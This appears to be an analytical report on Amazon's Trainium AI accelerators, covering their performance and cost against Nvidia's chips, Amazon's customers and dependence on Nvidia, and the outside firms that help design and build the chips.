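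When Trainium3 came out in December 2025, the natural comparison was with the GB300, but a company ordering chips a year later would compare it with Vera Rubin. On the AgentX figures, Vera Rubin is the better choice for a company that runs similar work and can get enough of the chips. Trainium3's successor, Trainium4, is designed to have five times the memory bandwidth. If it also did five times the work, it would match today's Vera Rubin per dollar as long as its hourly cost was no more than about one and a half times Trainium3's. But Nvidia will keep improving before Trainium4 arrives.

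### Training in ordinary PyTorch

AgentX covers only inference, so it doesn't show whether training costs less on Trainium3. The best recent account of training is the October 2026 trial by Chen and Patel. They used TorchNeuron, Amazon's new software for running PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write their models.

Until then, PyTorch programs ran on Trainium through a layer called PyTorch/XLA, which collected a program's operations and ran them later as a group. Researchers are used to seeing each operation run immediately, which makes mistakes easier to find. Those coming from Nvidia also had to insert special commands into their training loops and learn a different set of functions for dividing a model among chips, because PyTorch's own did not work.

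TorchNeuron runs operations immediately and supports PyTorch's compiler and its usual functions for using many chips. In principle, most programs need only one change, replacing the device name "cuda" with "neuron". But programs that need to be fast often include code written by hand for Nvidia's processors, and a researcher still has to find or write a Trainium version of that code.

Chen and Patel called the experience great. They particularly liked Amazon's profiler, which shows what each part of the chip is doing at every moment, and rated it well above Nvidia's and AMD's. The couple of bugs they ran into are still a reason for caution, because a subtle numerical error in training can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices.

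Amazon is working hard to close the gap with CUDA. It hired the engineer who led similar PyTorch work for Google's TPU, and it uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing. According to Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026), AI agents drive much of the evaluation. This should make it easier to cover the thousands of unusual functions that researchers use. Covering them is slow work for people, and CUDA's coverage of them has long been one of its main advantages.

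Nvidia's other advantage is the number of outsiders who improve its software. In AgentX's first months, developers contributed more than 70 improvements to the open-source programs that serve models, mostly for Nvidia and AMD chips. Trainium has begun to attract a few such projects, including RunAnywhere's *trnrt*, an open inference program that handles prompts of up to a million tokens and accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Amazon still has to do most of the work on Trainium's software itself.

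### Customers and critics

Anthropic is the most important customer to show that Trainium works at scale. Chen and Patel report that it uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to answer users' requests and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. A company would be unlikely to run its main product on chips that failed often or wasted much of its money. However, Anthropic has specialists who can program the chip at the lowest level, and Amazon is one of its largest investors. Shan and colleagues also list Anthropic among the buyers of Google's TPU, so its choice of Trainium doesn't mean it considers the chip the best for every job.

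Opinions were less favorable when Trainium3 came out. Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) cited observers who thought the chip trailed the competition in two key areas, starting with how it compared with Nvidia's chips. A single Trainium3 chip does have weaker specifications than its Nvidia counterpart. The AgentX results weaken part of that criticism, because the two did nearly the same work per chip on GLM. But Amazon submitted those results almost a year after the launch, and for only one model.

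## How much does Amazon still depend on Nvidia?

Amazon plans to install about a million Nvidia processors a year, and they probably still account for most of what it spends on accelerators. Dependence can mean more than a share of spending, though, and Amazon has made more progress on some kinds than on others. Four matter here:

- Share: how much of Amazon's accelerator spending and computing capacity goes to Nvidia.
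- Price: whether Amazon can get better terms from Nvidia by threatening to use something else.
- Supply: whether Amazon could keep adding accelerators if Nvidia delivered late or favored other buyers.
- Software: how many AWS customers will accept only Nvidia's chips because their programs rely on CUDA.

### Nvidia's share of new chips

Amazon shows no sign of winding down its Nvidia purchases. In December 2026, Garman said that AWS had built "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and would deploy 2 million more over the next two years, as Haranas reports. He gave no figure for the existing fleet. AWS also began renting out Vera Rubin UltraServers that day, and says they have 2.5 times the inference performance of its GB300 UltraServers. A year earlier, Jassy spoke of buying "a lot of Nvidia", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*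 (2025).

AWS has been adding its own chips even faster. In its results for the March quarter, Amazon (2026) reported that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), or about 2.25 million a year. If a million of them come from Nvidia and the rest are Trainium, Nvidia supplies 44% of the new chips.

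Counting chips understates Nvidia's share, because its processors cost more and the newest ones do more work. The table assumes that all the Trainium chips are Trainium3. The cost row uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of $2.31 an hour for a GB300 processor and $1.05 for a Trainium3. The last row uses AWS's figure for Vera Rubin and treats Trainium3 as equal to the GB300, since it nearly matched the GB300 per chip in AgentX.

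| Measure, for one year's new chips | Nvidia | Trainium | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 million | 1.25 million | 44% |
| Cost of running them all for an hour | $2.3 million | $1.3 million | 64% |
| Inference work, in GB300 equivalents | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 67% |

Vera Rubin probably costs more than the GB300, so Nvidia's share of the value may be higher than 64%. Trainium4 should reduce that share, but not before late 2027. Nvidia therefore supplies a little under half of Amazon's new accelerators and roughly two-thirds of their value.

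### What the chip revenue counts

People most often cite chip revenue as the measure of Amazon's progress. In July 2026, Amazon (2026) put the annual run rate above $25 billion, which means revenue of at least $6.25 billion in the June quarter. Amazon did not update the figure in October. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the call with analysts, Jassy said only that chip revenue was still growing by a triple-digit percentage, which means it had at least doubled in a year.

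The $25 billion covers Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, and only Trainium competes with Nvidia's accelerators. Amazon doesn't publish a breakdown, but its April figures allow a rough estimate of Trainium's share. In Jassy's letter to shareholders that month, Amazon (2026) put the chip business above $20 billion and AWS's entire AI business above $15 billion. Even if all the AI revenue had come from Trainium, about $5 billion of the chip revenue would have come from Graviton and Nitro. Trainium's share was probably well below three-quarters, because the AI business also includes rented Nvidia machines. By July both businesses had passed $25 billion, so the same comparison no longer gives a useful upper limit.

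Amazon's chip revenue is also rental income. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as the revenue from cloud machines that run on Amazon's chips. Compared with Nvidia's sales, the figure overstates the chip business because the rent also covers buildings, electricity and the rest of the server. But it also understates the business, because Amazon collects rent over the five or six years it expects a chip to last, while a chipmaker records the full price at once. Jassy estimated that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the business sold the year's chips to AWS and other buyers. Nearly all of that would be Amazon paying itself, so the estimate indicates the scale of production more than the money Amazon could collect.

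Amazon's chip business has grown quickly but unevenly. Converge Digest (2026) reports that it grew nearly 40% from one quarter to the next in early 2026. A quarter later, its run rate had risen from $20 billion to $25 billion, an increase of about 25% if both run rates were just above those round numbers.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Bedrock

By the end of April, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That equals nine years of revenue for Amazon's entire chip business at its July rate. Amazon describes the two largest known contracts by how many gigawatts of electrical power the data centers will have available for the chips.

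| Customer | Size | Terms Amazon has given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 5 gigawatts | Current and future Trainium chips, for training and for running its models |
| OpenAI | About 2 gigawatts | Trainium capacity through AWS, starting to grow in 2027 |

Together, these contracts could require 7 gigawatts, almost twice the 3.9 gigawatts that AWS added in 2025. Anthropic's part of that total is a maximum. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking (a hypothetical but reasonable figure), 7 gigawatts would power about 4.7 million chips. AWS would need almost four years to install that many at 1.25 million a year.

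According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI committed in February 2026 to spending $100 billion on AWS services over eight years, or an average of $12.5 billion a year. The companies have not said how much of that is for Trainium. OpenAI also rents Nvidia processors from AWS under a $38 billion agreement from November 2025, so one of Trainium's largest customers is adding to Amazon's need for Nvidia chips.

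Bedrock is the best evidence that Amazon has already shifted some kinds of work from Nvidia's chips to Trainium. Jassy wrote in April that the service ran most of its inference on Trainium. By October its token volume had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year, and AWS probably could not have served all that growth on Nvidia's chips while keeping Trainium in the majority. But Bedrock sells models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its demand for Trainium is not independent of theirs. If either lab's models became less popular, Bedrock would use less Trainium capacity too.

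Amazon also named smaller customers in its July results, including Uber, Pinterest, NEURA Robotics and the AI start-ups Poolside and TwelveLabs. Uber has been using Trainium3 to train the models it uses for its rides. These customers show that Trainium works outside the largest labs, but their contracts are probably small compared with 7 gigawatts.

Amazon has easily found customers for the chips it can make. In February, it expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of the year. In April, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from wide availability. But selling out is weak evidence of how Trainium would fare if customers could have as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

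### Amazon's stakes in its customers

Amazon owns part of both labs. Its results for the March quarter include a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic. In the June quarter, it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, also mostly from Anthropic. Together, these come to about $70 billion, more than twice AWS's operating profit of $31 billion over the same six months. The gains are increases in the estimated value of Amazon's stake, so they bring in no cash, and they are separate from the chip revenue.

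Amazon's investments in AI labs do cost it cash. In February 2026, it agreed to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI. It spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies in the first half of 2026, up from $1.7 billion in the same period of 2025. Amazon doesn't list the individual payments in its accounts, but its investments in the labs probably explain most of the rise.

Amazon's investment in an AI lab is much closer to a circular deal than the Qualcomm warrant is, because the lab can spend the money on renting Trainium. Amazon keeps a stake in the lab, which may or may not be worth the cost of supplying the chips.

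The labs also have their own revenue. In his letter, Jassy cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue running at nearly $30 billion a year in April. OpenAI's average annual payment to AWS under the February contract would take about 40% of that, before it paid its other suppliers. People are paying for what the chips produce, but the contracts rely on both labs continuing to grow quickly for years.

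The concentration creates a particular risk for Trainium. If one of the labs ran short of money, Amazon would lose both rent and part of the value of its stake, and would have to find new customers for the chips. A data center full of Nvidia processors is fairly easy to rent out again because most AI companies already have software that runs on them, but far fewer could use one full of Trainium chips. Amazon doesn't face this problem in the present shortage. 鲍 reports that short-term rentals of the previous Trainium generation cost more in the autumn than in the first half of the year, although old chips normally get cheaper.

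The two labs are also a poor guide to ordinary customers. Unlike a typical bank or retailer, they have specialists to program the chip and need so much capacity that they would struggle to get it all from one supplier.

### Bargaining over price

Amazon can get a lower price from Nvidia if Nvidia would miss its orders and believes Amazon might buy elsewhere. Amazon has a credible alternative in Trainium, its own chip, which beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar. It has also been adding other suppliers. In the spring it agreed to offer inference on chips from the American company Cerebras, and in September it signed with Qualcomm.

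Trainium gives Amazon little bargaining power over Nvidia for now. Buyers want more accelerators than the industry can make, so Nvidia could quickly sell elsewhere any processors that Amazon turned down. Neither company publishes the prices Amazon pays, so outsiders can't check whether Trainium has helped Amazon get a discount. Trainium has more likely changed how many Nvidia chips Amazon buys than what it pays for each. If the shortage ended, Trainium would give Amazon much more bargaining power.

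Jassy wrote that at scale, Trainium would save Amazon "tens of billions" of dollars in capital spending each year. To save $20 billion a year with 1.25 million Trainium chips a year, each chip would have to cost about $16,000 less than the Nvidia hardware it replaced. That is plausible for a chip that does nearly the same work as a GB300. It is less plausible for Vera Rubin, because Amazon would need several Trainium3 chips to replace each Vera Rubin processor.

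He also expected Trainium to give AWS an operating margin on inference several percentage points higher than other companies' chips would. A three-point advantage on AI revenue of $25 billion a year would add $750 million to annual profit. That is small compared with AWS's operating profit of $17.8 billion in the September quarter alone, though it would grow with the AI business.

Nvidia's prices hurt Amazon less than the size of its orders might suggest, because AWS passes the cost on to customers who ask for Nvidia machines, and rival clouds have to pay Nvidia too. The prices matter more where AWS sells tokens and customers don't care which chip produced them. There, a cloud company with its own chips, such as Amazon or Google, can undercut one without them.

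### Limits that apply to any chip

Trainium, as a second accelerator, protects Amazon against problems specific to Nvidia, but not against shortages of anything both chips need. Problems specific to Nvidia could include a fault in a new design or a decision to supply other customers first when a product is scarce.

TSMC makes both Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. Amazon benefits from having its own place in TSMC's queue through its Trainium orders. But packaging more Trainium chips may leave TSMC with less capacity to package Nvidia chips, some of which Amazon might have bought. A long stoppage at TSMC would halt deliveries of both.

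Memory became the most visible limit in 2026. Amazon raised its capital spending plan for that year from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and Jassy said the main reason was the higher cost of memory chips, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). HBM for Trainium can explain only a small part of the increase. Recent HBM has a contract price of $15 per gigabyte, so the 144 gigabytes on a Trainium3 chip cost about $2,200, and the HBM for 1.25 million chips would cost $2.7 billion. Even if that price doubled, the extra $2.7 billion would be far below the $20 billion increase. Most of the increase must come from ordinary server memory and from suppliers passing on their own memory costs.

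Designing its own chips leaves Amazon more directly exposed to memory supply and prices. Nvidia buys the HBM for its processors and, as the larger customer, probably gets better terms. For Trainium, Amazon or its partners have to buy the memory themselves, and Trainium4 will need twice as much per chip. The SRAM chip in Trainium3SR may ease this a little, but it needs more silicon from TSMC per gigabyte. AWS can recover some of the cost from customers. Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of the July call, reports that new long-term contracts will reflect higher component prices.

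In late 2025, Jassy thought power might be the industry's main bottleneck (Stratechery, *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*). AWS expects to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027. Its capacity is already booked for 2026 and most of 2027, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon earnings preview*, and for most of 2028 too, according to Statementdog's summary. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that AI demand will exceed supply through 2027.

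A limited electricity supply can favor Nvidia even when its chips cost more. Suppose a site with 100 megawatts earns $1 billion a year, and customers pay in proportion to the work they get. A chip that does 20% more work per watt would bring in another $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. That could justify paying more for Nvidia's Vera Rubin than for Trainium at some sites.

### NVLink in Trainium4

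Amazon may also come to depend on Nvidia for part of Trainium itself. In December 2025, Amazon announced that it was designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies' processors use Nvidia's NVLink connections. According to Haranas's account of Garman's speech a year later, Garman gave new targets for the chip but did not mention NVLink. The plan appears to stand, but it has not been confirmed recently. Amazon is also doubling the bandwidth of its own NeuronLink for Trainium4, so NVLink looks more like a second option than a replacement.

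AWS has to build racks for Nvidia's processors anyway, so a Trainium4 that fits the same racks, cables and cooling would save engineering work. AWS could also switch a rack from one chip to the other late in construction, once it knew which was available.

In return, Nvidia would earn money by supplying switches and connection technology for machines that contain none of its accelerators. Amazon's schedule for those machines would depend partly on Nvidia's. If Amazon can build its largest Trainium4 systems with NeuronLink alone, it can drop NVLink when the terms no longer suit it. But if only the NVLink version performs well, Amazon will have replaced Nvidia's accelerators, the most expensive part, and still depend on its connection technology.

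### Customers who want Nvidia

"Virtually all AI thus far has been done on NVIDIA chips," Jassy wrote in April. He added that some customers would always choose them. He argues that many others will move, citing what happened with ordinary processors. Nearly all of AWS's work ran on Intel until Amazon introduced Graviton in 2018, and now 98% of the thousand largest users of AWS's rented servers use Graviton.

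The comparison with Graviton makes Trainium look better than it should. A company counts as a Graviton user even if it runs only one program on Graviton and the rest on Intel processors, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how much work has moved. Moving to Graviton was also easier, because most programs for Intel processors need little more than recompiling, whereas developers have to rewrite any hand-written Nvidia code for Trainium. AWS made TorchNeuron open source in October, so outsiders can now help improve it.

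How strongly a customer is attached to Nvidia depends on what it buys from AWS. Companies that rent whole machines choose the chip themselves, and many already have CUDA code. Garman said they come to AWS for security, networking and having their other data nearby, which are reasons to rent Nvidia chips from AWS rather than from another cloud. AWS chooses the chip for customers who use Bedrock, and it can move them from Nvidia to Trainium overnight without asking, as long as the answers are as good and arrive as fast.

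The second kind of business is growing faster. According to Millward, inference now makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, and Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as AWS's server rental business. If he is right, customers will become less attached to Nvidia's software, mainly because fewer of them will deal with chips and only partly because developers will learn to use Trainium.

CUDA code also appeals to customers because it runs on any cloud and in a company's own data center. A program written specifically for Trainium runs only on AWS, so a customer that adopts the chip loses some bargaining power against Amazon. Amazon could remove that drawback by selling the chip.

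### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon moved in steps toward selling its chips to other companies. Jassy wrote in April that it was "quite possible" Amazon would one day sell racks of them. By July he saw a "real chance" of it, Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. On the October call, he announced that outside sales would begin at the end of 2027 and said that customers had kept asking for them.

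Xie and colleagues expect Trainium3 to be the chip Amazon sells to outsiders, and think Amazon has a good case for selling Graviton as well. Amazon should be installing Trainium4 by then, so it could sell Trainium3 and keep most of the Trainium4 chips for AWS. Trainium3 would be a two-year-old design competing with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and perhaps Vera Rubin's successor, so Amazon would have to compensate with a low price.

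One possible reason for Amazon to sell chips even though it can't meet demand in its own cloud is that it may run short of powered buildings before chips. A buyer with its own data center supplies the power and the building, and Amazon still earns a profit on the hardware. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to TSMC capacity. That link would make sense if Amazon expects to have secured more production by late 2027 than AWS can install, but a shortage at TSMC would make outside sales harder to supply.

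Amazon may also want to sell chips to bring in cash sooner. AWS pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts to bill customers, and then collects rent for years. When Amazon sells a chip, it receives the full price within months. In the twelve months to September 2026, its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Selling a tenth of its Trainium output would reduce that shortfall but not close it.

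Selling Trainium chips to other companies would reduce Amazon's dependence on Nvidia only indirectly. It would spread Trainium's design costs over more chips, and the buyers would write software that AWS customers could use too. It would also make Amazon a direct competitor of Nvidia while Amazon was still waiting for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's processors. Google is in the same position with its TPU and still buys from Nvidia, so the conflict is evidently manageable.

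Amazon has to adapt its Trainium servers before it can sell them to buyers with no connection to AWS. It builds the servers around its own Nitro cards and network, and its engineers repair them. Outside buyers will need a version that works with ordinary equipment, along with technical support. Nvidia has sold complete systems of this kind for years.

### Qualcomm's part in Amazon's spending

If Amazon spends the full $60 billion with Qualcomm over ten years, it will average $6 billion a year, or 2.7% of the $220 billion it plans to invest in 2026. Amazon expects to invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, so the percentage will probably fall. Its capital spending in the September quarter was $75.9 billion, according to 鲍, or about $6 billion a week.

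The $220 billion also pays for buildings, warehouse robots and satellites, so the percentage may understate Qualcomm's importance to Amazon's AI plans. At a hypothetical $10,000 to $30,000 per chip, $6 billion would buy 200,000 to 600,000 accelerators a year, or 9% to 27% of the number AWS now installs. The share would be lower if some of the money went to optical links and manufacturing services.

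If each of the 2 million Nvidia processors that AWS plans to add costs $40,000 including its share of the rack, again a hypothetical price, Amazon would spend $80 billion on them in two years. That is a third more than it would have to spend with Qualcomm over ten years to earn every share in the warrant.

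## Which companies help Amazon turn its designs into chips?

Amazon relies on many outside companies even for the chips it designs itself. Annapurna decides how a Trainium chip will work and describes its circuits. For Trainium3, the Taiwanese design firm Alchip then did much of the layout, Synopsys provided the circuits for the links under license, and Astera Labs and Credo supplied parts that connect the finished chips. Marvell filled Alchip's role on Trainium2.

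Amazon says little about its design partners. *Hyperscaler Custom Silicon Disclosures*, an anonymous research page about Marvell's customers, found only general remarks about partnership in AWS's keynotes and no named supplier in the risk factors of Amazon's annual report. Most public information about which company does which work therefore comes from analysts who follow the chip supply chain.

### What Annapurna keeps and what it buys

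SemiAnalysis published the most detailed account when Trainium3 came out in December 2025. Annapurna designed the architecture and logic, and did some of the most critical physical design itself. Its engineers made their own library of cells, the small standard circuits that a layout repeats millions of times, and worked on arranging the main blocks. This work, a newer manufacturing process and a decision not to speed up 16-bit arithmetic let them double the speed of 8-bit arithmetic without using more silicon or power. Alchip did the rest of the layout and designed the package.

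Annapurna licensed the SerDes circuits for NeuronLink from Synopsys, which sells ready-made circuit blocks as well as chip design software. NeuronLink runs over PCIe, the usual connection between components inside a server. Amazon would have gained little by designing these circuits itself, because they have to follow a published standard, and a fault in them could have ruined the whole chip.

Amazon's choice of memory supplier mattered more for decode. Trainium2 and Trainium3 both have four stacks of HBM, with 1,024 data connections per stack. Samsung's memory for Trainium2 carried 5.7 gigabits per second on each connection. For Trainium3, Amazon switched to SK Hynix and Micron, whose parts carry 9.6:

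4 stacks × 1,024 connections × 9.6 gigabits ÷ 8 = about 4,900 gigabytes per second

The same calculation for Trainium2 gives 2,900, so the whole increase in bandwidth comes from faster memory parts. SemiAnalysis expects Trainium4 to have eight stacks of HBM4, which has twice as many connections per stack.

Other companies build the servers and racks. According to 黃's *亞馬遜AWS擬外售AI晶片！世芯漲停超車聯發科 12檔概念股一次看* (2026), AWS executives have publicly named Taiwanese partners including TSMC, the server makers Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, and the network equipment maker Accton. 黃 also lists partners known only through industry reports and investors' research, including Wiwynn for rack assembly, Delta for power supplies, and several makers of circuit boards, cooling parts and cables. These firms will matter more once Amazon sells Trainium to outsiders, because it plans to offer complete racks rather than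 single processors, according to DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026).

### What a design partner earns

A full-service partner does the layout, orders the wafers, memory and packaging, and sells the finished chips at a markup. Under a narrow contract, the buyer pays the partner for engineering and orders the parts itself. The difference can be worth billions of dollars.

Suppose Amazon wants a million chips. Parts and manufacturing cost $4,000 per chip, and the partner spends $150 million on engineers' time to design the layout and package. These figures are hypothetical, but the margins are within the range Bajarin gives for such suppliers.

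| Contract | Partner's revenue | Partner's gross profit | Partner's gross margin | Amazon's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service, high margin | $8.3 billion | $4.15 billion | 50% | $8.3 billion |
| Full service, low margin | $5.2 billion | $1.04 billion | 20% | $5.2 billion |
| Design only | $0.3 billion | $0.15 billion | 50% | $4.3 billion |

The design-only partner earns as high a margin as the most expensive full-service partner, but on a twenty-eighth of the revenue, so margin is a poor guide to how much a partner makes from a chip. Revenue can also be a poor guide, since most of the $5.2 billion in the second row goes straight to TSMC and the memory makers.

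Amazon takes on more risk when it buys the parts itself. If one package in ten fails its final test, Amazon loses the memory inside as well as the processor, which adds $444 million to the cost of a million working chips. A full-service partner that charges a fixed price per working chip would absorb that loss. Amazon would still pay less in total than under either full-service contract, provided it had the staff to manage the suppliers.

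Amazon uses both kinds of arrangement for Trainium3. SemiAnalysis reports that the chip has two sets of masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print the circuits. Alchip owns the set code-named Anita and buys the components for those chips from TSMC. Annapurna owns the other, Mariana, and buys the components itself. Alchip did about as much design work on both, but it should earn less revenue from Mariana, which accounts for most of the chips. SemiAnalysis does not explain why Amazon kept Anita. Perhaps Amazon wanted access to Alchip's production slots at TSMC, or wanted to avoid paying for every wafer in advance.

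Alchip's shares briefly rose by the daily limit on December 1, 2026, after reports of Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside AWS. If most of those chips come from Mariana, Alchip's revenue will grow more slowly than the number of chips. According to 黃, Amazon has bought Alchip shares in a private placement, so it would share in any gain.

### Why divide the work?

The simplest reason for Amazon to use more than one design partner is price. SemiAnalysis describes Amazon as a hard bargainer that leaves Alchip and Marvell much less profit than Broadcom gets from its custom chips. A buyer can bargain that hard only if another firm could take over the work.

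Hiring a second firm also reduces the damage if one is late. Amazon may be installing 1.25 million Trainium chips a year, and at that rate a three-month delay would leave it about 310,000 chips short. Paying another firm $150 million for a rival layout would add $150 to the cost of each chip in the example above, a small expense for protection against a shortage of that size.

Dividing the work among suppliers has drawbacks. Each one has to learn the design, and when a chip fails, the layout firm, the package designer and the owner of the link circuits can each blame the others. Amazon needs someone who understands all of their work well enough to settle the dispute. The Next Platform's *Trainium* describes Marvell's business as helping cloud companies that want their own chips but lack the expertise to finish them. Annapurna has gained more of that expertise with each generation, so it can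 buy less of it from others.

### From Trainium2 to Trainium4

| Chip | Layout and package | Other reported roles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Marvell | Alchip helped with the package | Analysts' reports |
| Trainium3 | Alchip | Some of Marvell's link circuits may remain | A detailed analyst account, though one news report names Marvell |
| SRAM chip in Trainium3SR | Unknown | None | Amazon calls the chip its own |
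| Trainium4 | Probably Alchip | Marvell, Nvidia | Analysts disagree about Marvell |

In December 2024, when AWS was installing 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, SemiAnalysis wrote that Amazon was increasing production "with Marvell and others". A year later, it reported that Marvell had taken far too long over Trainium2 and had trouble designing the interposer, the base that connects the processor to its HBM, and that Alchip had to step in as a result.

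Amazon then had Marvell and Alchip compete for Trainium3. Marvell proposed putting the link circuits on a chiplet, a separate small piece of silicon in the same package. These circuits gain little from the newest manufacturing process, so a chiplet can save money, but it makes the package more complicated. Amazon chose Alchip's version, which keeps the link circuits on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. According to SemiAnalysis, Marvell lost because of its record on Trainium2.

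SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the opposite in the same week, naming Trainium3 among the chips that Marvell helps AWS design and manufacture. It mentioned this only in passing, in an article about a Marvell acquisition, and gave no details of the work. The account from SemiAnalysis, which sells investors a model of accelerator production, is more convincing because it gives the code names, the owner of each mask set and the design that Marvell had offered, although it does not name its sources. The two accounts may overlap slightly, because SemiAnalysis thinks Trainium3 inherited a few of Marvell's link circuits from Trainium2.

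SemiAnalysis expected several design firms to work on two versions of Trainium4, with Alchip leading the physical design of both. One would use UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, and the other would use Nvidia's NVLink. According to NAND Research, NVLink Fusion includes a chiplet that goes inside the customer's package, so the NVLink version would make Nvidia a supplier of silicon for Trainium. SemiAnalysis thought this version could be late, because the chiplet adds testing and Nvidia's engineers would be busy with Vera Rubin. It also thought Nvidia would charge Amazon a margin well below its usual 75% or so, to keep its links in Amazon's racks even when the racks use other accelerators.

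Marvell's part in Trainium4 is the most disputed. According to *The Brutal Truth About Marvell Technology and the Hyperscale Custom Chip War*, analysts at the investment bank Benchmark believed Marvell had lost both Trainium3 and Trainium4, but Matt Murphy, Marvell's chief executive, replied that the company had the bookings and firm orders to prove them wrong. MT Newswires' *Marvell Technology to Remain 'Key Supplier' for Amazon AWS Trainium4 Chip* reports that RBC Capital Markets also disagreed with Benchmark's view in January 2026. RBC expected Amazon to keep using two suppliers and Marvell to be in a position to win more than half of the market open to it.

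These views are at least partly compatible. Marvell could be a "key supplier" by selling the chips around Trainium4 while Alchip does the layout, and Murphy's orders could be for those surrounding chips or for more of an older Trainium. Murphy can see the orders and outside analysts can't, but he also has an incentive to present them favorably. As late as December 2026, 黃 wrote that brokers expected Alchip to win the Trainium4 design work. Production is due in the second half of 2027, so Amazon must have assigned that work long before, and the brokers were guessing at a decision it had already made.

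### Marvell's five-year agreement

Nobody disputes that Marvell is an Amazon supplier. In December 2024, it announced a five-year agreement with AWS (Marvell, 2024). The agreement covers several generations of products, including custom AI chips, digital signal processors for optical links and copper cables, PCIe retimers (chips that restore a weakened signal partway along its route), optical modules for links between data centers, and Ethernet switch chips. Marvell also agreed to use AWS's cloud.

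Marvell's agreement looks much like the one Qualcomm signed in September 2026, which also covers custom silicon, optical technology and cloud services. The two agreements overlap until late 2029, so Qualcomm and Marvell will probably compete for some of the same optical orders.

Amazon evidently did not promise Marvell every generation of chip in their "multi-generational" agreement. Shortly after the companies announced it, Bloomberg (2024) argued that the deal made Marvell less likely to lose chip designs to competitors. A year later, Trainium3 reached customers with Alchip's layout. Since a chip this complex takes well over a year to design and manufacture, Amazon had probably chosen Alchip before it signed with Marvell. Qualcomm has not announced a promise of every generation either.

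### The SRAM chip and Cerebras

No design partner is publicly known for the SRAM chip in Trainium3SR. Dotson treats the chip as Amazon's own design, as do Xie and colleagues. But Trainium3 is also Amazon's design, and Alchip did much of its layout, so an outside firm may well have worked on the SRAM chip. Qualcomm said in September that it was already in production for Amazon, but it has not linked that work to this chip.

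AWS had already turned to an outside company, Cerebras, for fast decode. In the spring of 2026, it agreed to deploy Cerebras processors alongside Trainium in its data centers, as IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, nearly 200 times as much as Groq's chip. Even so, it would take at least 25 WSE-3s to hold Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters at one byte each.

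In this pairing, Trainium handles prefill and Cerebras handles decode, which Amazon's own SRAM chip does in Trainium3SR. Buying from Cerebras let AWS plan a fast service before its own chip was ready. Now that Amazon has previewed that chip, Cerebras has to offer AWS something better or cheaper, or supply capacity that Amazon can't yet make.

### Connections between chips

The largest Trainium3 UltraServer needs more switches than accelerators. SemiAnalysis counted 368 switches and 144 accelerators in the first version. Each accelerator has 160 PCIe lanes (signal paths). It uses 64 to reach other accelerators on its circuit board, 80 to reach the rest of the rack, including 16 spares, and 16 to reach the server's second rack.

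Astera Labs was to supply the main switches, as well as retimers for the circuit boards. Amazon planned to start with Astera's 160-lane switch because it was available early, then move to a 320-lane model and eventually to one that uses UALink. In the 64-chip UltraServer, which SemiAnalysis expected to account for most Trainium3 chips in 2026, the 320-lane switch cuts the number of switches per rack from 16 to 8. Any chip can then reach any other in its rack through a single switch.

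Broadcom's reported role in Trainium is small. Amazon designed the 144-chip machine so that it could use a 144-lane Broadcom switch if Astera's was not available, which is possible because both companies follow the PCIe standard. On the circuit boards, where four chips share 256 lanes, Amazon can use eight 32-lane switches, four 64-lane switches or two 128-lane switches, depending on which is cheapest per lane that month. NVLink would not give Amazon this flexibility, because Nvidia controls the technology.

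Credo supplies active electrical cables that connect Trainium servers to the first layer of network switches. These are copper cables with signal-restoring chips in the ends, and Amazon prefers copper there because it costs less than optical links. Amazon also earns warrants by buying from Credo and Astera, which lowers the effective cost of their products. SemiAnalysis estimated the effective discount on Astera's products at about 23% and calculated that Credo's warrants had become worth more than the purchases required to earn them.

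Optical links carry data beyond the first switches and between buildings, where Qualcomm's optical DSPs would most naturally fit. Optical links may eventually replace copper inside the UltraServer too. In December 2025, Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, a start-up that uses light to connect accelerators. Dave Brown, a vice president at AWS, endorsed the technology in Marvell's announcement but did not announce an order. He said optical links would "play an important role in the future of AI infrastructure". Fintool reports that Marvell expects Celestial's revenue to reach a run rate of $500 million by the last quarter of its fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and $1 billion a year later. Until then, Trainium's short links will mostly stay on copper.

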